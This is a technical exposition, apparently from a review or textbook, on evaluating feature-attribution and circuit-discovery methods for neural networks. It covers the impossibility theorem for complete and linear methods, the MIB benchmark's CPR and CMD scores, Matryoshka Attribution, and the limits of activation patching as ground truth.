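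A high correlation between scores before and after the weights are randomised needn't mean that the scores are wrong. For example, a linear model with weights 1, 1 and 1 and inputs 10, 1 and 0 has gradient-times-input scores of 10, 1 and 0. If randomisation changes the weights to −2, 0.5 and 3, the scores become −20, 0.5 and 0. The absolute scores keep the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, even though the scores are exact for both models.

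A method can also pass the check despite large errors. The first-order estimate for the GELU unit that moves from −3 to 2 has the wrong sign, but it is proportional to the unit's output weight, so randomising that weight changes the estimate and the method passes. The check can detect a method that ignores the weights, as the z⁺ rule nearly does in deep networks, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still lists failed sanity checks among the common problems of attribution methods.

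### The impossibility theorem

A test can show that a method fails on a particular model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that a whole class of methods can't guarantee success. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline.
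- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the scores for each model.

Both properties hold for integrated gradients and for SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily satisfy. The task is to infer from the scores how the model behaves near the input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output.

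An example with one feature shows the idea of the proof. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1:

1. Model A is M = x. Its output rises from 0 to 1, and keeps rising after the input.
2. Model B rises from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1. It passes through 1 at the input and keeps falling.
3. The output goes from 0 to 1 in both models, so completeness forces a score of 1 for both.
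4. Raising x to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9.

Any rule for reading the scores must treat the two models alike. If it predicts that the output will rise with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they do for a random guess. The construction works because the model's slope can change anywhere between the baseline and the input, and completeness fixes only the total change in output between them.

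With several features, completeness alone determines only the sum of the scores, but linearity extends the argument to individual features. For example, if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, integrated gradients and SHAP score each function separately, so the same bend can go undetected in any of them.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in the class. Because A and B are chosen to be indistinguishable, it doesn't show that integrated gradients does no better than chance on a typical trained network. Completeness still holds, so the score of 1 in the example correctly gives the change in output between the baseline and the input.

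Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but the theorem is narrower than that. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but presents a different result, about rankings of correlated features. When equally good models rely on different features, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

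### Where the gradient stands

The gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It also distinguishes the two models in the example, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), the preprint that presents the theorem, proves that the gradient succeeds at a sufficiently local task where complete and linear methods can fail.

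Curvature limits the range over which the gradient reliably predicts the sign of a change in output. For a single feature, the sign is guaranteed to be right when the gradient's estimate is larger than the greatest possible error, |M′| · |δ| > ½ · L · δ², where L is the bound on curvature. This holds for any nonzero change smaller than 2|M′|/L. For the GELU unit at −3, the slope is −0.012 and L is 0.798, so the guarantee covers only changes smaller than about 0.03.

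A similar argument applies to the gradient for larger changes to the input. Two models can have the same slope at the input and bend in opposite directions just beyond it, so the gradient gives no information about behaviour further away. Integrated gradients loses information about behaviour near the input because its attributions must add up to the total change from the baseline.

On a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input satisfies completeness with a baseline of zero, as shown earlier. But dividing each score by its nonzero input recovers the slope, so the method still succeeds at the local task. The theorem doesn't apply because this class of models isn't rich enough. In such a network, M(cx) = cM(x) for every positive c, so the output follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the class can't contain model B.

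### Judging a method on a stated task

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define the task before choosing a method. Their examples include identifying spurious features, which a model uses although they aren't truly related to the label, and finding a change to an application that would reverse a decision. They find that once the task is clear, evaluating the model many times can outperform more complicated attribution methods. With models A and B, for example, running each one at x = 1.1 answers the question directly.

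A small experiment by Yeh and colleagues illustrates the advantage of matching an explanation to a task. They trained two classifiers on images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people guessed from explanations which half the classifier had used. They were right 47% of the time with the gradient and 53% with integrated gradients, about the same as chance. With scores optimised to predict the effect of removing either half, they were right 88% of the time. However, each figure comes from only 32 answers, and removing each half and rerunning the classifier would show which half it used without any explanation.

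In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't limit their method, which learns a ranking of a model's internal components. The first is that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, so completeness doesn't constrain it. This alone does little to exempt the method from the theorem, because the same is true of a ranking derived from integrated gradients, and that ranking can't contain more information than the scores behind it.

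Their second reason is stronger. The method directly minimises a loss that the user chooses, such as how much of a behaviour is lost when only the top-ranked components keep their original activations. This is the kind of method Bilodeau and colleagues call for. But a low loss is evidence about the intervention used in that loss, and a ranking that preserves a behaviour may not predict how the output responds to a small change in one component.

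## Testing attributions to internal components

Tests of input attributions have to replace part of the input with something artificial, such as a grey square. Tests inside a network can instead patch a component, replacing its value with the one it takes on another prompt. Researchers either patch one component at a time and compare each true effect with its estimate, or patch all but the top-ranked components and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

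### Comparing estimates with single patches

Suppose five components have true effects of 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0. One method estimates every effect at half its true size. Another gets four effects exactly right but estimates the second at 0.5 instead of 6. Four common measures rate the two methods differently:

| Measure | All halved | One miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the two largest effects, as a share of the range of true effects | 40% | 27.5% |
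| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.82 |
| Kendall correlation (share of pairs in the right order minus share in the wrong order) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Overlap between the estimated and true top two | 100% | 50% |

Only the first measure penalises the halved estimates. Dividing by the range, instead of by each component's own effect, keeps the error from becoming very large when a true effect is close to zero.

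Correlations over a whole model depend mostly on components with little effect. Only 705 of the 10,296 pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small include one of the top five heads, so a correction can improve the top of a ranking without changing the overall correlation much. Zhang and Wang found that five second-order steps raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2% on a year-completion task in GPT-2. Across their tasks, the second-order correction left Kendall correlations about the same or slightly higher.

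### Keeping only the top-ranked components

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether the top-ranked parts of a model can together produce a behaviour. It covers the "John and Mary" task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B.

Most methods on the benchmark score edges. An edge is the contribution that one component's output makes to a later component's input. The first-order score for an edge, called edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. The test then works as follows:

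1. Keep the top-scoring edges, up to a chosen share of the total. This is the circuit C.
2. Replace all the other edges with their values on a corrupted prompt that has a different correct answer.
3. Measure m(C), the original answer's logit minus the corrupted prompt's answer's logit.
4. Compare it with m(N) for the full model and m(∅) for a model in which every edge has its corrupted value.
5. Repeat for ten circuit sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges.

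The faithfulness of a circuit is the fraction

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

If m is 3 for the full model, −1 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, then f = 3/4. f can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that favour the wrong answer. If leaving them out raises m to 5, then f = 6/4 = 1.5.

Mueller and colleagues combine the ten values into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better, and methods score well by finding components that support the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so the best score is 0. Circuits score well on CMD when they match the full model, including any components that work against the right answer. For CMD, the benchmark ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores.

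Testing a circuit alone doesn't show whether the rest of the model could also do the task, so Jafari and colleagues also measured completeness, the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which should be close to 0. They measured both faithfulness and completeness for subject-verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, although RelP takes only one backward pass.

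### What CPR rewards

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora et al.) identifies two flaws in CPR. First, faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for poor values at others. Second, the ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but CPR measures area on a linear one, so large circuits dominate the score.

The table shows both problems for two invented rankings. The weights come from the trapezoidal rule that the benchmark uses to calculate the area.

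| Share of edges kept | Total weight in CPR | Faithfulness, ranking A | Faithfulness, ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.014 | 1 | 0 |
| 2% to 10% | 0.135 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.400 | 1 | 4 |
| 100% | 0.250 | 1 | 1 |
| **CPR** | | **1.00** | **2.25** |
| **CMD** | | **0** | **1.55** |

The top 0.1% of edges in ranking A reproduce the full model's behaviour. Ranking B recovers none of that behaviour until 20% of the edges are included, but its CPR is more than twice as high. Even a random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25, because f has to rise to 1 between the last two circuit sizes.

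Arora and colleagues propose another score, compactness. They replace f with the share of prompts on which the circuit favors the original answer, which can't exceed 1, and calculate the area on a logarithmic scale. Ranking A would score 1. Ranking B would score 0.28 if its circuits failed on every prompt at sizes below 20% and succeeded on every prompt from 20% up.

### How the methods compare

Edin and colleagues list CPR scores on the benchmark's public test set. The last column gives the average score over eleven combinations of model and task. Some methods take too much time or memory to run on the larger models, so they have no average.

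| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| EAP (first-order) | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients, moving activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients, moving inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| GIM (modified backward pass) | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |
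| Uniform gradient sampling (learned mask) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 | – |
| Ensemble of EAP variants and a learned mask | 2.23 | 1.88 | 1.22 | – |
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – |

Averaging gradients along a path clearly improves on the first-order estimate by this measure, but hardly at all by CMD. The CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report average 0.075 for EAP and 0.068 for integrated gradients over inputs, compared with 0.72 for random rankings. GIM also roughly matches integrated gradients on CMD. It does better on CPR, and Edin and colleagues suggest that this is because it separates positive from negative effects, since CMD ignores the sign of the scores. The same explanation would fit EAP's results.

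*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark's private test set. Ensembles did best on CPR, while a method that filters out unstable edges did best on CMD. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner. Results also varied by model. For example, a method that scores whole paths had a CPR of 2.24 for GPT-2 on the names task, but only 0.35 for Qwen-2.5.

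Matryoshka Attribution has since achieved a much higher CPR. In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that it ranked first on the official leaderboard, with an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranged from 46% to 343% across combinations of model and task. The leaderboard still accepts entries, so the ranking may change.

The method learns a mask, which sets how much of each component's own activation to keep:

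1. Give every component a score of zero.
2. Choose at random how many components to keep, k.
3. Add the same constant to every score and apply a sigmoid, choosing the constant so that the results add up to k. These are the mask values.
4. Set each component to a mixture of its own value and its value on the corrupted prompt, in the proportion given by its mask value.
5. Run the model, and use gradient descent to change the scores so that the original answer does better.
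6. Repeat from step 2.

Every component starts with the same mask value, so they all move together. Arora and colleagues prove that the first update is the gradient at the mixed activations times the activation difference. Averaging this update over k gives a form of integrated gradients. Later updates account for interactions, because the gradient for one component then depends on which others the mask has mostly kept.

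A CPR of 5.6 indicates a poor match between the circuits and the model. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 and a weight of 0.25 in this average, so the smaller circuits must have an average faithfulness of about 7. Their logit difference in favor of the right answer is therefore much larger than the full model's. CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, which can't be less than the distance of the average from 1, so these circuits must have a CMD of at least 5.6 − 1 = 4.6. Training encourages such large logit differences because the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

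The compactness results are better evidence that Matryoshka Attribution finds small working circuits. In tests on several kinds of component, it either beat integrated gradients on compactness or came close. It beat integrated gradients when Arora and colleagues made small values of k more common during training, though this lowered its CPR somewhat. Two older mask methods, each trained for a single circuit size, had high CPR but scored lower on compactness than even the first-order estimate.

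Arora and colleagues also compared the rankings of whole layers and heads. Matryoshka Attribution and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly but MLP layers differently. Exact patching supported Matryoshka Attribution's ranking of MLP layers, which is consistent with the large first-order errors for whole MLP layers.

### When the two kinds of test disagree

GIM has the highest average CPR in the table above, but Zhang and Wang found that it estimated the effects of single attention heads significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. For the five most important heads on GPT-2's names task, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. On Llama-3.1-8B, the errors were 30.6% and 19.8%. The exception was GPT-2's years task, where GIM had a slightly lower error but was still worse at identifying the top heads.

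GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components at once, and a circuit test changes many components at once. An example shows how a method can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose heads A and B supply the same information, so either one is enough to add 1 to the output. Head C independently adds 0.2. The full model's output is 1.2, and patching all three heads reduces it to 0.

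Patching one head at a time gives true effects of 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C. A method that shares the joint effect of A and B between them gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so it is wrong about both A and B. But its ranking produces a better circuit curve:

| Heads kept | Faithfulness, ranked by exact single effects (C, A, B) | Faithfulness, ranked by shared effects (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
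| 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.56** | **0.72** |

The exact effects give a poor ranking for building a circuit, because they put A and B last even though the model needs one of them.

Interactions may not explain the whole discrepancy. The benchmark scores edges and uses the difference between two logits, whereas Zhang and Wang scored heads and used the log-probability of the correct word. GIM also uses the half rule, which can make estimates too small. Underestimates increase the measured error even if the ranking is unaffected, but in that case they don't change the result of a circuit test.

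### Models with known circuits

For an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true circuit, so researchers can only compare the results of interventions. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this problem with transformers trained to implement a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used this approach to train a model to do the names task with a chosen set of edges, then measured how often a method scored an edge in the circuit above one outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

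| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, moving activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, replacing edges with their average values | 0.78 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 |
| EAP, using corrupted prompts | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, moving inputs | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

Exact patching did worse than chance, while EAP, a first-order estimate of the same effects, did well. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it takes so long, and it tests each edge independently. EAP also treats edges independently, so independence alone can't explain why exact patching did worse. It could explain the difference if the gradient detects redundant edges whose effects disappear under a full patch, as Nanda suspected for backup heads, but nobody has tested whether that happened here.

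The random rankings averaged 0.44 over three seeds, so differences of a few hundredths between methods may be noise. The test also uses only one model and one task. A model trained to follow a chosen circuit may have less redundancy than one trained only on text.

### Variation between samples

The circuit a method finds also depends on the prompts used to find it. Zhang and Wang cite *Mechanistic interpretability as statistical estimation* (2026), in which Méloux, Peyrard and Portet document that EAP-IG gives unstable results when its prompts or settings change.

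A competition entry by Nikankin and colleagues, described by Arad and colleagues, addresses instability in the sign of attribution scores. Some edges had positive EAP-IG scores on some prompts and negative scores on others, even within the same task. The entry bootstraps the prompts and removes edges whose average score keeps changing sign across resamples.

Suppose an edge has an average score of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 25 prompts, the standard error is 0.1, so the sample average has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. With 100 prompts, that falls to about 2%. If a circuit is built by ranking edges by signed score, a wrong sign can move an important edge from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

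The filtering method did well on CMD overall but scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where plain EAP scored 0.09. That task has only 110 training prompts and 50 private test prompts, so sampling variation may have contributed.

### The corrupted prompt and the output metric

Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If the corrupted prompt swaps John and Mary, patching tests how the model chooses between the two names in the sentence. If it replaces one name with a random name, patching tests how the model favors a name in the prompt over one that isn't there. Different components may be responsible for these two behaviors, so two accurate attributions can produce different circuits.

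A method also has an advantage if it uses the same replacement values as the test. The benchmark's circuit tests use corrupted prompts. On the names task in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with corrupted prompts and 0.29 with average activations. On the model with a known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on a replacement value, average activations did slightly better.

The approximation error also depends on the corruption, which determines δ. Zhang and Wang tried random words, activations from other prompts, and zeros. Their second-order correction reduced the error by about 78% to 90% in most cases, but by only 12% in one Pythia-1B run with random words, where the changes in activation were unusually large.

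The choice of output metric determines which effects count. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logits of both "John" and "Mary". Removing it doesn't change the difference between them, so the component has no effect if the metric is logit difference. But if Mary's logit falls from 3 to 1 and John's from 1 to −1, while the exponentiated logits of all other words still sum to 20, Mary's probability falls from 47% to 12%. The component would then count as important if the metric were log-probability.

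### What activation patching leaves open

Component-level tests use activation patching results as the ground truth. Patching gives the exact effect of one intervention, but it doesn't measure how important a component is in general. In the three-head example, patching A has no effect while B is intact, but has an effect of 1 once B is patched.

Measuring every combination would settle this, but Arora and colleagues note that n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Testing every subset of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would take about 2 × 10⁴³ forward passes. Researchers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and a circuit curve tests only ten, all taken from a single ranking.

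Patching also creates combinations of activations that the model might never produce. The model computed each replacement value, but the rest of the network still has activations from the original prompt. If the model responds unusually to this mixture, activation patching counts that response as part of the true effect, and an attribution method that predicts it perfectly will get a perfect score.
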